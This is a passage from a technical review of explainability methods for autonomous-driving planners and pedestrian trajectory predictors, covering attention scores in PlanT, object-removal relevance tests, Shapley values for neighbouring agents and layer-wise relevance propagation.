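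Some of the published examples are impressive too. When the ego vehicle merges into a lane, PlanT's attention is highest on vehicles approaching from behind. In another scene, two nearby cars are driving away quickly, and the highest attention goes to a more distant car behind them, which the ego vehicle would hit if it didn't brake. But Renz and colleagues also report that the highest attention sometimes goes to a vehicle very close behind the ego vehicle, while the relevant one ranks lower.

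### What the score can't detect

This test removes the other vehicles from the expert's input but not from PlanT's. A high RFDS therefore shows that attention finds vehicles that matter for driving safely, but not that PlanT's own plan depended on them.

RFDS alone couldn't distinguish PlanT from a planner that ignores other vehicles. A planner that always drove straight ahead at a fixed speed would have an RFDS of about 100 if it also output a vehicle ranking copied from the expert's own collision check. PlanT drives well, so it must use the other vehicles somehow, but that evidence comes from its driving and not from its RFDS.

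A ranking can also get a low RFDS because it accurately reflects a flawed planner. PlanCNN's ranking is arguably the more faithful of the two, since it directly measures how much each vehicle affects PlanCNN's plan, yet it scored 14 points lower. PlanCNN may have sometimes relied on the wrong vehicles, and its ranking correctly showed this.

Renz and colleagues take the table as evidence that PlanT is more explainable than networks like PlanCNN. But the two rows differ in both the network and the method of ranking, so the gap could come from either. Renz and colleagues could easily have separated these effects by deleting vehicles from PlanT's input list and ranking them by how much its plan changed.

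RFDS also doesn't penalize two kinds of mistake. When the road is clear, no vehicle matters, but attention still ranks one first. The expert checks for a collision with that vehicle, finds none and drives on, so the false alarm doesn't lower the score. If two slow cars block both lanes, the expert brakes for the one in its own lane whether or not it is shown the other. The expert normally brakes because of a single vehicle, so a ranking only needs to get that one right.

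Some of the expert's collisions happen because it predicts a crash, stops in the middle of an intersection and blocks other traffic. An expert that checks fewer vehicles will stop less often, which may offset some of the points it loses by missing a vehicle.

The closest vehicle is also a weak baseline, because it is often beside or behind the ego vehicle. The nearest vehicle ahead in the same lane would have been a much stronger one, especially since the Longest6 routes mostly involve driving in a straight lane, as Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*. When they compared attention and distance with labels from human drivers, attention no longer did better. PlanT's attention had an average precision of 0.572, and distance had 0.630.

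### PlanT 2.0 and what it reacts to

*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) extended the planner to harder scenarios. Its input list now includes moving pedestrians, emergency vehicles, construction obstacles, stop signs and traffic lights, and covers objects up to 100 metres ahead. The network also receives the road layout, the route and the speed limit. It has 41.4 million parameters, 8 layers and 8 attention heads, and was trained on about 500,000 scenes driven by PDM-Lite, a newer rule-based expert.

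It outputs eight waypoints, which give the ego vehicle's position every quarter of a second, and 20 path points, which give the shape of its route at intervals of one metre. The controller calculates the target speed from the distance between the third and fourth waypoints, so a gap of 2.5 metres means 10 metres per second. It uses the path points to steer. Each waypoint and path point has its own vector inside the network, with its own attention weights, so attention can differ between speed and steering.

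Gerstenecker and colleagues looked for faults in PlanT 2.0 by editing its input list, without relying on attention. They found that the model steers around a construction site because of the traffic cones. When they removed the cones and left the warning sign, the planned path ran straight into the obstacle. When they moved the whole site into the opposite lane, the path still swerved as if the site were in the ego vehicle's lane.

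They also rotated the ego vehicle while oncoming traffic was blocking its way around an obstacle. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed rose abruptly, although the traffic was still there. The expert pulls out only when the road is clear, so the planner had apparently learned to treat its own angle as a sign that it was safe to go. A ranking of vehicles can't show this because it doesn't include the angle.

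### Removing every object from the input

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez ran PlanT 2.0 on more than 80,000 scenes, each a single frame from a simulated drive in one of two CARLA towns. In each scene, they removed one object, reran the planner, put the object back and repeated this for every other object within range. The car didn't keep driving after a removal, so this part of the test is open loop.

They define the relevance of object $o$ as

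$$R_o = \max\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{\text{ADE}_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right),$$

where $\Delta v_o$ is the change in planned speed and $\text{ADE}_o$ is the average distance between the path points before and after the removal. An object is relevant if $R_o$ is greater than 1. Suppose removing a slow car ahead raises the planned speed from 6 to 11 metres per second and moves the path by 0.3 metres on average. The two ratios are 2.5 and 0.2, so the car's relevance is 2.5.

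PlanT 2.0's output depends slightly on the order in which the objects are listed. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured these variations and set the thresholds of 2.0 metres per second and 1.5 metres at the 99th percentile. This guards against mistaking noise for an effect, but it also makes the standard for relevance very strict. A car that makes the ego vehicle slow down by 1.9 metres per second, or almost 7 km/h, counts as irrelevant if it hardly changes the path, and attention that highlights it counts as wrong. Averaging each plan over many orderings would have reduced the noise and allowed lower thresholds.

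They calculated attention scores in three ways. "Last" averages the final layer's weights over its heads. "Sum" adds the weights from all layers and heads, as Renz and colleagues did. "Rollout" multiplies the layers' weights together. In each case they added up the scores for the two waypoints that determine speed and for all 20 path points.

This total has ten times as many terms for steering as for speed. Suppose one car has a weight of 0.5 for each of the two waypoints and 0.01 for each path point, and a second car has 0.1 for each of the 22 points. The totals are 1.2 and 2.2, so the second car ranks higher, even if the planned speed depends almost entirely on the first. Scoring speed and steering separately would have avoided this.

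Lusvarghi and Gozalvez rank objects by attention score and look for a sharp drop to decide which ones attention identifies as relevant. Starting from the top, they divide each object's score by the next one down and stop at the first ratio above a threshold $\beta$. The object just before the drop and all those ranked above it count as highlighted. If no ratio exceeds $\beta$, no object is highlighted.

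### Where attention succeeded and where it failed

Recall is the share of relevant objects that attention highlighted, and precision is the share of highlighted objects that were relevant. "Last" did worst on both measures at every threshold. "Sum" found more of the relevant objects, while "Rollout" raised fewer false alarms. These are the results for "Sum", with recall and precision each at the threshold that suited it best overall:

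| Measure | Straight road, one lane | Straight road, several lanes | Intersection, one lane | Intersection, several lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one relevant object | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Recall, two relevant objects | – | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Precision, one highlighted object | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision, two highlighted objects | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

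The recall rows use $\beta = 1.1$ and the precision rows use $\beta = 2.0$, so the same highlights cannot produce both sets of figures. The lane counts are per direction of travel, and none of the straight single-lane scenes had more than one relevant object.

Attention tracks relevance when exactly one object matters, especially on straight, single-lane roads, where it identified that object 98.3% of the time. The relevant object is usually the vehicle directly ahead. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that PlanT 2.0 learned to focus on that vehicle because PDM-Lite sets its speed based on the distance and relative speed of the object in front. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require training the planner on a different expert.

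The same tendency could explain the low precision. Attention highlights the car in front even when it is so far away or moving so fast that removing it changes little. On straight single-lane roads, about 72% of single highlights were false alarms. At one intersection, attention highlighted a car ahead that was already leaving and missed another that was crossing the ego vehicle's path.

Precision can be low even when the ranking is good, because every highlight is a false alarm in a scene with no relevant object. If attention always highlighted the car in front, and that car mattered in 28% of scenes, precision would be 28%. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez don't report how many scenes had no relevant object. They also don't compare attention with a random ranking, which would probably have done much worse in scenes with many objects.

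The recall of about 48% with two relevant objects is less damaging than it looks, because the cutoff rule partly explains it. Suppose the two relevant cars score 5 and 4 and everything else scores 0.5 or less. The ranking is perfect, but 5 divided by 4 is 1.25, which is above 1.1, so the rule selects only the top car and recall is 50%. With $\beta = 2.0$, recall would be 100%. A ranking that always put one relevant object first, with a clear gap below it, would also get 50%, wherever it placed the other. Checking how often both relevant objects were in the top two would distinguish these cases.

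Lusvarghi and Gozalvez also compared how strongly attention and relevance separate relevant objects from irrelevant ones. They used only scenes in which all three attention methods had found every relevant object, and divided each relevant object's score by the average score of the irrelevant ones. At the 95th percentile, this ratio was about ten times larger for measured relevance than for attention. So even when attention picks the right objects, a car that largely determines the plan may look only somewhat brighter on an attention map than cars with no effect.

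### Do the two studies contradict each other?

The results are compatible. A ranking scores well on RFDS if it puts the one critical vehicle first, and attention in PlanT 2.0 usually identifies the relevant object when there is only one. Attention did worst on false alarms and second relevant objects, which RFDS does not penalize. The planners also differ in their inputs, their experts and the vectors from which the researchers read attention, so some of the gap may come from these differences rather than from the tests.

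The two tests can give opposite results for the same highlight, as one of Gerstenecker and colleagues' examples shows. A parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. PlanT 2.0 correctly slows down for it from a distance, but at less than 6 metres it plans to drive at 36 km/h as if the car weren't there, and causes a collision. Suppose attention highlights the car at that moment. The highlight is right under RFDS, because an expert that received only this car would brake for it. It is probably wrong under Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's test, because removing a car that the planner is already ignoring should hardly change the plan.

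A developer diagnosing this fault needs the result based on removal, because the planner failed to take the parked car into account and the highlight suggests that it did. The RFDS result is more useful for choosing which objects deserve more computing time, because the parked car is the one to watch.

Renz and colleagues present attention scores as explanations of PlanT's decisions, but RFDS doesn't support that claim. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's results count against it, at least for PlanT 2.0 in complex traffic. But their conclusion that attention is "correlational rather than causal" is a little too broad. The weights are part of the calculation that produces the plan, so changing them can change the plan. The experiment shows that the size of a weight doesn't reliably predict what happens when the object is removed.

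### A test that would answer both questions

A better test would use one planner, one set of routes and the same rankings throughout. First the expert, as in RFDS, and then the planner would drive with only the top-ranked vehicle in its input. PlanT suits this test because its input describes only the current moment, so it has no memory of vehicles that enter and leave the list. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes an open-loop version that ranks agents by interaction score instead. It predicts the self-driving car's path from only the few highest-scoring agents and compares the result with a prediction from the same number of nearest agents.

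If the expert drove well and the planner drove badly, attention would identify the vehicles that matter, but the planner would also rely on others. If the planner drove much as it normally does and the expert crashed, attention would accurately show which vehicles the planner relies on, but the planner would neglect some that matter. If both drove as well as they do with every vehicle in view, that would be good evidence that attention identifies the relevant vehicles and that these are enough for the planner.

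The planner should also be tested with the top-ranked vehicle removed from its input. If it relies on that vehicle, it should collide far more often than when a random vehicle or the nearest vehicle ahead in its lane is removed.

Removing one vehicle at a time can still miss vehicles that duplicate each other's effect, such as two stopped cars side by side. *Agent Prioritization for Autonomous Navigation* (Refaat, Ding and colleagues, 2019) describes a method at Waymo that helps with this. It plans once with no agents and once with a single agent, and measures that agent's influence by the difference between the two plans. Each of the two stopped cars would then show its full effect. For a scene with 20 objects, removing each one and adding each one alone takes 42 runs, including one with every object and one with none. The original PlanT needs about 11 milliseconds per run, so this would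 take less than half a second.

The closed-loop part would be slower because driving scores are noisy. PlanT's score of 81.36 on Longest6 had a standard deviation of 6.54 across three evaluations, so detecting a difference of a few points between rankings would take many repeated drives.

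## Shapley values and the use of neighbouring agents

A Shapley value averages the effect of adding a vehicle to scenes that contain every possible combination of the other agents, from none of them to all of them. It therefore gives credit to agents whose effects duplicate each other, which deleting one agent at a time from the full scene misses. When researchers used Shapley values to measure how much neighbouring agents improve the accuracy of well-known trajectory predictors, they found almost no improvement on the standard datasets.

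### One half for each pedestrian

Let $N$ be a set of $n$ agents, and let $v(S)$ be a number that the network produces when only the agents in group $S$ are present, such as how hard the car brakes. The Shapley value of agent $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

The bracket is the change when agent $i$ joins group $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the agents in $S$ are there when $i$ arrives, if all the agents enter the scene in a random order. So the Shapley value is the average change an agent makes when it arrives.

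In the earlier example, either of the two pedestrians is enough to make the car brake. Braking is 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise, so removing only one changes nothing, and each scores 0 in a single-deletion test. The Shapley value averages what a pedestrian adds over both orders in which the two can enter the scene. The first to enter adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each pedestrian gets 1/2.

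Now suppose the car can steer around one pedestrian but not two, so it brakes only if both are there. The pedestrian added second contributes 1, so each again gets 1/2. Single deletion gives each pedestrian a score of 1 here and 0 in the first case, so it distinguishes two cases that Shapley values treat alike. A developer who wants to know whether the car would still brake with one pedestrian gone needs the deletion test too. Shapley values are also a poor guide to the smallest set of inputs that a prediction needs. *MinShap* (2026) points out that an input can get a positive value even if it adds nothing once all the others are known, as with each pedestrian in the first case.

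Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. He proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, players with identical effects get equal shares, a player who never changes the result gets 0, and when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games. In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) doubt that these conditions suit statistical models. They argue that most groups of inputs make bad models, so it is unclear why an importance score should depend on those models. They also see no reason why importance should add up when inputs interact. The first objection is weaker for traffic than for most data, because removing half the agents from a street still leaves a plausible traffic scene.

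The formula also leaves open how to remove inputs and which behaviour of the model to measure. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that 26 explanation methods differ only in these two choices and in how they summarise the results, and Shapley values specify only the summary. Suppose a child and a parent always walk together, and a predictor uses only the child's position. If removing the child means deleting the child from the trained network's input, the parent's Shapley value is 0. If it means making the best prediction from the remaining information, the parent's position reveals the child's, and the two get equal values. Verdinelli and Wasserman describe this effect in regression models, where an input that plays no role in the outcome can get a large Shapley value because it is correlated with inputs that do.

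### How much neighbours improve accuracy

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, applied Shapley values to the prediction error of four trajectory predictors. They measured error with minADE for PECNet, which outputs only a set of paths, and with the negative log-likelihood for Social-STGCNN, Trajectron++ and their own variant, Trajectron++Edge. The negative log-likelihood is high when the network assigned a low probability to the true path.

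They removed a neighbour by cutting its connection to the target inside the network, as if it had never been in the scene. The target's own past can't be removed this way, so they replaced it with an agent that stands still. They rejected the more common replacements, zeros and random samples, because these still send the network some signal.

Neighbours come and go, so averaging the value of "neighbour 3" over many scenes would be meaningless. Makansi and colleagues instead took the largest value among the neighbours in each scene and averaged that over the scenes:

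$$\phi_{\text{social}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{j}\ \phi_j\Big]$$

Here a positive $\phi_j$ means that neighbour $j$ made the prediction more accurate. The control is an added agent from another scene, or from another moment in the same scene, whose Shapley value is also computed. This random agent should contribute nothing, although a pedestrian might still have to walk around it.

Three of their datasets are standard benchmarks. ETH-UCY has 1,536 pedestrians in five scenes, the Stanford Drone Dataset (SDD) has over 11,000 agents on a university campus, and nuScenes covers urban driving. The fourth, SportVU, tracks the ten players and the ball in professional basketball games, where each player's movement depends on the others'.

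On the three benchmarks, the target's past contributed by far the most. The social interaction score was close to zero and almost identical to that of a random agent. On the basketball data, the target's past still contributed the most, but neighbours contributed much more than random agents did.

Makansi and colleagues also removed all the neighbours at once. The table gives minADE with and without them. The values are in metres for most of the benchmark results, in pixels for PECNet on SDD, and in the dataset's own unit for SportVU.

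| Predictor | ETH-UCY | SDD | nuScenes | SportVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN | 0.45 → 0.45 | – | – | – |
| PECNet | – | 9.29 → 9.28 | – | 7.95 → 9.78 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.30 → 0.31 | 1.35 → 1.35 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 4.86 → 6.62 |
| Trajectron++Edge | 0.30 → 0.30 | 1.39 → 1.39 | 0.26 → 0.26 | 4.78 → 7.49 |

Removing all neighbours raises Trajectron++'s error by at most a centimetre or two on ETH-UCY. On basketball, it raises the error by 36%, and by 57% for the Edge variant. The original Trajectron++ merges all neighbours of one type before processing them, whereas the Edge variant has a separate connection for each neighbour, so it can treat a teammate and an opponent differently.

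The basketball result shows that the method can detect the use of neighbours, which rules out the simplest objection. It also shows that these designs can learn interactions when doing so improves prediction on the data.

Removing neighbours from a trained network does not show whether a network trained without them would do worse. Makansi and colleagues tested this by training Trajectron++ on ETH-UCY from scratch without neighbours. The average minADE was 0.30 metres both with and without neighbours, and in one of the five scenes the network trained without them did slightly better (0.58 metres against 0.61).

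These results contradict the paper that introduced PECNet, *It Is Not the Journey but the Destination* (2020). The paper says the network's attention-based exchange of information between pedestrians plays a "crucial role", because the error on SDD was 10.23 pixels with it and 10.56 without it. But that experiment removed the whole module, which on SDD runs three rounds of extra processing, so the 3% gain could come from the extra layers rather than the neighbours. Makansi and colleagues kept the layers and removed only the neighbours, and the error didn't rise.

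### Arrows that don't affect accuracy

All of these predictors compute values that one could draw as arrows between agents. PECNet, for example, calculates an attention weight for every nearby pedestrian. On SDD, a plot of these weights would appear to show who influences whom, even though the network predicts just as accurately with all connections between agents removed.

PECNet first predicts an endpoint from the target's own past, and uses the neighbours only afterwards, to fill in the route to that point. An attention map over the neighbours therefore cannot explain where the predicted path ends. This design also explains why, in the basketball results, removing all the other players raised the average error along the path from 7.95 to 9.78 but left the error at the final position unchanged at 17.38.

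*Trajectron++* (Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2020) gives attention weights to types of agent rather than to individual agents. It adds up the information from all neighbours of the same type, applies attention to these totals, and attaches the result to the target's encoded history. In a dataset of pedestrians only, there is a single total, so its weight is always 1 if the weights sum to one, as they usually do. The target's history reaches the decoder by a separate route, as it does in Messaoud and colleagues' network.

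Makansi and colleagues also gave Trajectron++ a component that learns an explicit interaction graph, a map of which agents affect which, and trained it on one ETH-UCY scene with three different settings. The error was 0.31 or 0.32 metres with the learned graph and fell slightly, to 0.30 metres, after they removed all the graph's connections.

*Ring-based Spatial Transformer* (2026), which predicts the number of pedestrians from the buildings around a place, compares attention directly with Shapley values. Attention was highest on the zone within 100 metres, but according to SHAP that zone contributed little to the prediction. The paper relies on SHAP to measure contributions. This task differs from predicting paths, but Jain and Wallace found the same disagreement in text classifiers.

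### Errors and outputs

Makansi and colleagues conclude that the target's past is the only feature the predictors use on the benchmarks. Their experiments support the narrower claim that neighbours don't make the predictions more accurate on average. The experiments measure only error, and a neighbour can change a prediction without improving it.

Suppose a neighbour always moves the predicted path 30 centimetres to the left. If this reduces the error in half of the scenes and increases it by the same amount in the other half, the neighbour's average effect on the error is zero, even though its effect on the output is 30 centimetres in every scene. An investigator who asks whether the network reacted to a cyclist needs the effect on the output, while the effect on the error is more useful to someone deciding whether a network can learn about interactions from a dataset.

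The results show signs of such changes. Removing the neighbours left Social-STGCNN's minADE on ETH-UCY at 0.45, but its negative log-likelihood rose from −1.05 to −0.95, so its output must have changed. For Trajectron++ on nuScenes, the same measure improved slightly, from 0.52 to 0.50. It would be straightforward to repeat the calculation with the predicted position in place of the error. SHAP and LossSHAP, both listed in *Explaining by Removing*, differ in this way.

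Taking the maximum hides harmful neighbours too. If two neighbours have values of 0 and −0.2, the scene's score is 0, the same as if the network had ignored both. Makansi and colleagues interpret a score of zero as meaning that the network uses none of the neighbours, but it may have used harmful ones. The score is better evidence that few neighbours were helpful. In a crowded scene with both helpful and harmful neighbours, the maximum would be positive, so cancellation between them is unlikely to explain a score near zero.

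The comparison with random agents also slightly favours real neighbours, because the largest of ten noisy values is usually higher than a single noisy value, even if the underlying values are the same. This makes the near-equality on the benchmarks more convincing, since real neighbours scored no higher despite the advantage. On basketball, it could explain part of the gap. Adding ten random players and taking the maximum of their values would have been fairer.

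### The choice of a motionless target

Makansi and colleagues measure the contribution of an agent's past against a baseline in which the agent stands still, which makes that contribution look very large. In the usual ETH-UCY test, which covers 12 positions over 4.8 seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.3 metres per second is on average 3.4 metres from the starting point. A network that predicted no movement would be wrong by about that much, so in minADE the past would be credited with roughly three metres, mostly for showing that the person is walking at all. On the same bar chart, a neighbour's contribution of 10 centimetres would hardly be visible.

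A pedestrian's past motion might add very little to a prediction that assumes they keep walking in the same direction at the same speed. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, found that extending the last observed step gave an average error of 0.39 metres on ETH and UCY. Two leading neural networks that also output a single path had errors of 0.44 and 0.45 metres.

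The motionless target also affects the neighbours' values, because the target's past is one of the players in the game. In half of all orders, a neighbour enters while the target is still motionless. If the neighbour reduces the error by 0.2 metres for a walking target but does nothing for a standing one, its Shapley value is only 0.1. The experiment that removes all neighbours at once doesn't have this problem, since the target keeps its real past throughout. Its results agree closely with the Shapley values, which is a good reason to believe that the small values aren't just a product of the baseline.

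### Is there anything to learn from neighbours?

A small value may also mean that the recordings contain little interaction. Schöller and colleagues tested this on ETH and UCY with two networks, each trained in three versions. One version had no information about other pedestrians, another had the recent paths of the 12 nearest, and a third had their true future paths. Neither the recent nor the future paths reduced the error. The simpler network's error was 0.42 metres without information about others, 0.47 with recent paths and 0.44 with future paths, and the other network's errors were 0.41, 0.45 and 0.44.

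Schöller and colleagues offer two explanations: interactions rarely change pedestrians' paths much, or they are too complex for these networks to learn. Their third version doesn't separate the two, because one network predicted a path straight into a standing group even though it had received the group's future positions. Anyone could have predicted that the pedestrian would go around, so the networks were at least part of the problem.

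Makansi and colleagues think the data are the more likely explanation. People on a campus or in a shopping street mostly walk towards their destinations and adjust only to avoid collisions, and a simple linear filter predicts most of these paths well. The average social interaction score over a whole benchmark can therefore be close to zero even if the network handles the few real interactions correctly. Hard cases are much more common in basketball. In one scene where the target joined a counter-attack, the ball and three other players contributed strongly and the target's past contributed relatively little. In another, the target's past accounted for nearly everything. The rare scenes matter most for a self-driving car, so it would be useful to compute the score on only the benchmark scenes in which someone swerves or stops for someone else.

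### Influence in the street and influence in the network

Makansi and colleagues discuss when their Shapley values show that one road user actually influences another. They compare their method to Granger causality, a 1969 definition under which one time series causes another if the first one's past improves predictions of the second that already use all other available information. Interpreting the values as real influence assumes that influences take time to act, that no hidden cause affects both agents, and that the predictor makes full use of its information.

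The second often fails in traffic. If the input leaves out the traffic lights, a neighbour who stops at a red light helps to predict that the target will stop, although neither affects the other. The third fails whenever a network hasn't learned to use an interaction, so a value near zero can't establish that two people ignored each other. Makansi and colleagues point out that if a researcher already knows that one agent influenced another, a value near zero shows that the predictor has failed to learn the interaction.

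Testing only whether the network's error depends on an input requires none of these assumptions. Cutting a connection and rerunning the network is an experiment on the network, so its result holds whatever caused the pedestrians to move as they did.

The results may also depend on how an agent is removed. Makansi and colleagues cite an argument that measuring the strength of a causal influence requires replacing a feature with random values, and that leaving it out can give the wrong answer. They compared the two methods for Trajectron++Edge on basketball, replacing each removed player with players from other games and averaging the results. The values differed only slightly. A court with three players is also an off-distribution input, which may account for some of the 57% rise in error without neighbours. Random replacement avoids this problem by keeping the number of players normal, and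 neighbours still mattered. However, the comparison covers only one predictor on one dataset.

### Helpful and harmful neighbours in newer predictors

Jost and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2026 with five newer predictors. QEANet and LAformer predict one vehicle at a time on nuScenes, and MTR and EDA do so on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. BeTop predicts two interacting agents together, also on Waymo's data. The researchers trained BeTop three times and each of the others five times, from different random starting points.

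They computed a Shapley value for each surrounding agent, again based on the error, and called agents that improved the prediction Super Agents and those that made it worse Confounding Agents. In an insertion test on QEANet, they added a small group of helpful agents, starting with the most helpful, and then a larger group of harmful ones. The error fell as they added the helpful agents and rose as they added the harmful ones. The rise was much steeper on new scenes than on the training scenes, which suggests that the network had memorised irrelevant details of its training data.

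The table gives minADE in metres for three conditions. The nuScenes figures use five predicted paths.

| Predictor | All agents | Only helpful agents | No surrounding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.203 | 1.106 | 1.317 |
| LAformer | 1.604 | 1.560 | 1.913 |
| MTR | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

Newer predictors clearly depend on neighbouring agents. Removing all neighbours raises the error by 9% for QEANet, 19% for LAformer and between 24% and 28% for the three predictors tested on Waymo's data. This revises the 2022 finding, as Jost and colleagues say. It also weakens the explanation that predictors can't learn about interactions from nuScenes, since QEANet and LAformer benefited from neighbours on that dataset even though Trajectron++ did not. The tests weren't identical, though. Makansi and colleagues averaged over several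 types of agent, and their errors on nuScenes were so much lower that their cases were probably easier or covered a shorter time.

Some of the increase may occur because the empty scenes differ from the training data. Training the newer predictors without neighbours, as Makansi and colleagues did with Trajectron++, would show how much of the increase this explains.

Jost and colleagues also conclude that the good and bad effects nearly cancel, but this is true of only some of their results. In negative log-likelihood, the measure they used to sort the agents, the harmful agents undo about two thirds of the gain from the helpful ones for QEANet and three quarters for LAformer. In minADE, they undo 46% and 12%. For MTR and EDA, they undo only about 3%.

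Noise alone would produce harmful agents, even if the network had not learned the misleading pattern that the word "confounding" implies. If every neighbour shifted the predicted path by a few centimetres in a random direction, some shifts would be towards the true path. Anyone who knew the true path could lower the error by keeping only those neighbours. Jost and colleagues needed the true paths to pick the helpful agents, so no predictor could be sure of matching the middle column's results on the road.

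Their comparison of training runs suggests that noise is a large part of it. When they ran a single trained QEANet five times, it was consistent about which agents helped. But five copies trained from different starting points disagreed about as much as if each had tossed a coin, in which case all five would agree on one agent in 16. An importance map from one copy may therefore be accurate for that copy but reveal almost nothing about another with the same design, training data and accuracy. Caraker and colleagues' theorem predicts this kind of instability for cars that move together, but here the instability affected neighbours in general.

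To reduce the harmful effects, Jost and colleagues added a component that compresses the information about surrounding agents during training. It lowered MTR's error from 0.700 to 0.683 metres and removed the gap in error between using all agents and using only the helpful ones. However, BeTop's error rose from 0.988 to 1.018. Agreement on which agents helped was still low across separately trained copies of MTR with the new component.

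Other recent work also finds that neighbours matter, provided that the network gets some help in using them. *Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions* (2025) reports that networks often don't predict well if they have to learn interactions from the data alone. The predictor in *Socialality Anchors* (2026) sorts neighbours into those walking with the target and those who aren't. Its accuracy fell when the researchers removed the groups or assigned them at random, so it must have been using information about the neighbours.

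### Cost and approximation

An exact calculation needs $v(S)$ for every possible group of agents, so the network must run $2^n$ times for $n$ agents. Jost and colleagues limited their analysis on Waymo's data to scenes with at most 24 agents. A scene with 24 agents needs 16,777,216 runs, which would take 51 hours at 11 milliseconds per run, the speed of the original PlanT.

The usual shortcut is to estimate the values by drawing some of the possible orders at random, adding the agents one by one in each, and averaging the changes each agent makes. With 100 orders, 24 agents need about 2,400 runs, or less than half a minute at the same speed. If an agent's effect varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the average over 100 orders has a standard error of 0.01 metres. This is precise enough for an agent that matters, but an agent whose true value is 0.005 metres could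 easily get the wrong sign, and the sign decides whether it counts as helpful or harmful.

Retraining the model for each group of agents takes much more computation than removing agents from the input of a trained model. Verdinelli and Wasserman warn that it can require thousands of refits. They recommend a slightly modified version of leaving out one input at a time, because it takes less computation and is easier to interpret, though they accept that it also gives misleading results when inputs are correlated.

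Even exact Shapley values only approximate what the network does. They replace $2^n$ numbers with $n$, on the assumption that the effect of a group is the sum of its members' effects. Verdinelli and Wasserman show that the values solve a weighted least-squares problem, so they are the best fit of this kind for one particular weighting of the groups. The fit can still be bad, as in the first pedestrian example, where each value is 1/2. The sum for one pedestrian alone therefore predicts half braking, but the car brakes fully. A researcher can check the fit by running the network on a few groups and comparing the results with the sums. Large differences mean that the agents' effects depend strongly on one another.

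## Tests on pedestrian path and crossing predictors

Some pedestrian predictors output a path, while others output only the probability that a person will cross the road in front of the car. A single probability is easier to explain than a path. But crossing predictors often use the car's own speed as an input, which a heat map can't display.

### Relevance propagated back from a predicted velocity

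Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a prominent relevance-propagation method, divides each neuron's share of the output, called its relevance, among the neurons in the layer below. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 2 and received 3 from one neuron below it and 1 from another. A simple rule splits the relevance in the same proportion, into 1.5 and 0.5. If $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$ and $R_{i\to k}$ is the part that goes to neuron $i$ in the layer below, then

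$$\sum_i R_{i\to k} = R_k, \qquad R_i = \sum_k R_{i\to k}$$

The first equation is the conservation rule. If it holds in every layer, the input scores add up to the output. The rule doesn't determine how to divide that total. An equal split into 1 and 1 would also satisfy it, so the scores depend on the heuristics that determine each split.

In *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds*, Kothari, Kreiss and Alahi (2020) adapted LRP to networks that predict a pedestrian's next velocity. The networks divide the area around the person into a grid of 16 by 16 cells, each 0.6 metres wide. Each cell contains the relative velocity of any neighbour there in the version called D-Grid, or the neighbour's encoded history in S-Grid. Because the predicted velocity has two components, $v_x$ and $v_y$, Kothari and colleagues propagated each one back separately and added the two scores for each input.

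Adding the scores for the two velocity components makes the result depend on the direction of the coordinate axes. The conservation rule makes the combined scores sum to $v_x + v_y$. For a person walking at 1 metre per second along the x-axis, the total is 1. If the same person walks diagonally, with components of 0.71 and −0.71, the total is 0. A neighbour with a score of 0.2 for one component and −0.2 for the other also gets a combined score of 0, despite affecting both. Separate scores for speed and sideways movement would avoid this.

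Kothari and colleagues present two real scenes as evidence that the explanations are reasonable. In one, D-Grid's relevance is highest for a distant pedestrian on a collision course, while S-Grid's stays on a nearer person. In the other, D-Grid's relevance moves from one potential collision to the next, while S-Grid predicts a path between two people whom most pedestrians would walk around. Kothari and colleagues conclude that D-Grid's decisions fit human intuition and that LRP is an effective tool for understanding them.

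This is a test of plausibility. Sensible scores counted for the network and odd scores against it, so no result could have counted against LRP. A simple test of faithfulness would be to delete the distant pedestrian and check whether the predicted velocity changes. An empty grid cell is a normal input, so the off-distribution problem would be small.

The networks do use information about neighbours. On real recordings selected for interactions, a version without this information had an average error of 0.60 metres and a predicted collision rate of 13.6%. D-Grid's error was slightly lower, at 0.56 metres, but its collision rate was 5.4%. An error in metres can therefore greatly understate what neighbours contribute, which is a caveat to Makansi and colleagues' finding that information about neighbours barely improves accuracy on ETH-UCY.

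### Sensitivity within three centimetres

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TrajPAC*, approximate a path predictor's error around one recorded scene with a much simpler function. They shift every past coordinate of the target and its neighbours at random by up to 3 centimetres, run the predictor, and measure the error of the closest of 20 predicted paths. After many repetitions, they fit

$$\tilde{\Delta}(X) = X\cdot\alpha + \beta,$$

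where $X$ lists all the coordinates. The fit minimises $\lambda$, the largest gap between the fitted and the measured errors. The size of each coefficient in $\alpha$ is the predictor's sensitivity to that coordinate, and averaging the sensitivities along each person's path gives a ranking of the people.

The method comes with a probabilistic guarantee if the number of samples $K$ is large enough:

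$$K \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\eta} + 2T_p(N+1) + 1\right)$$

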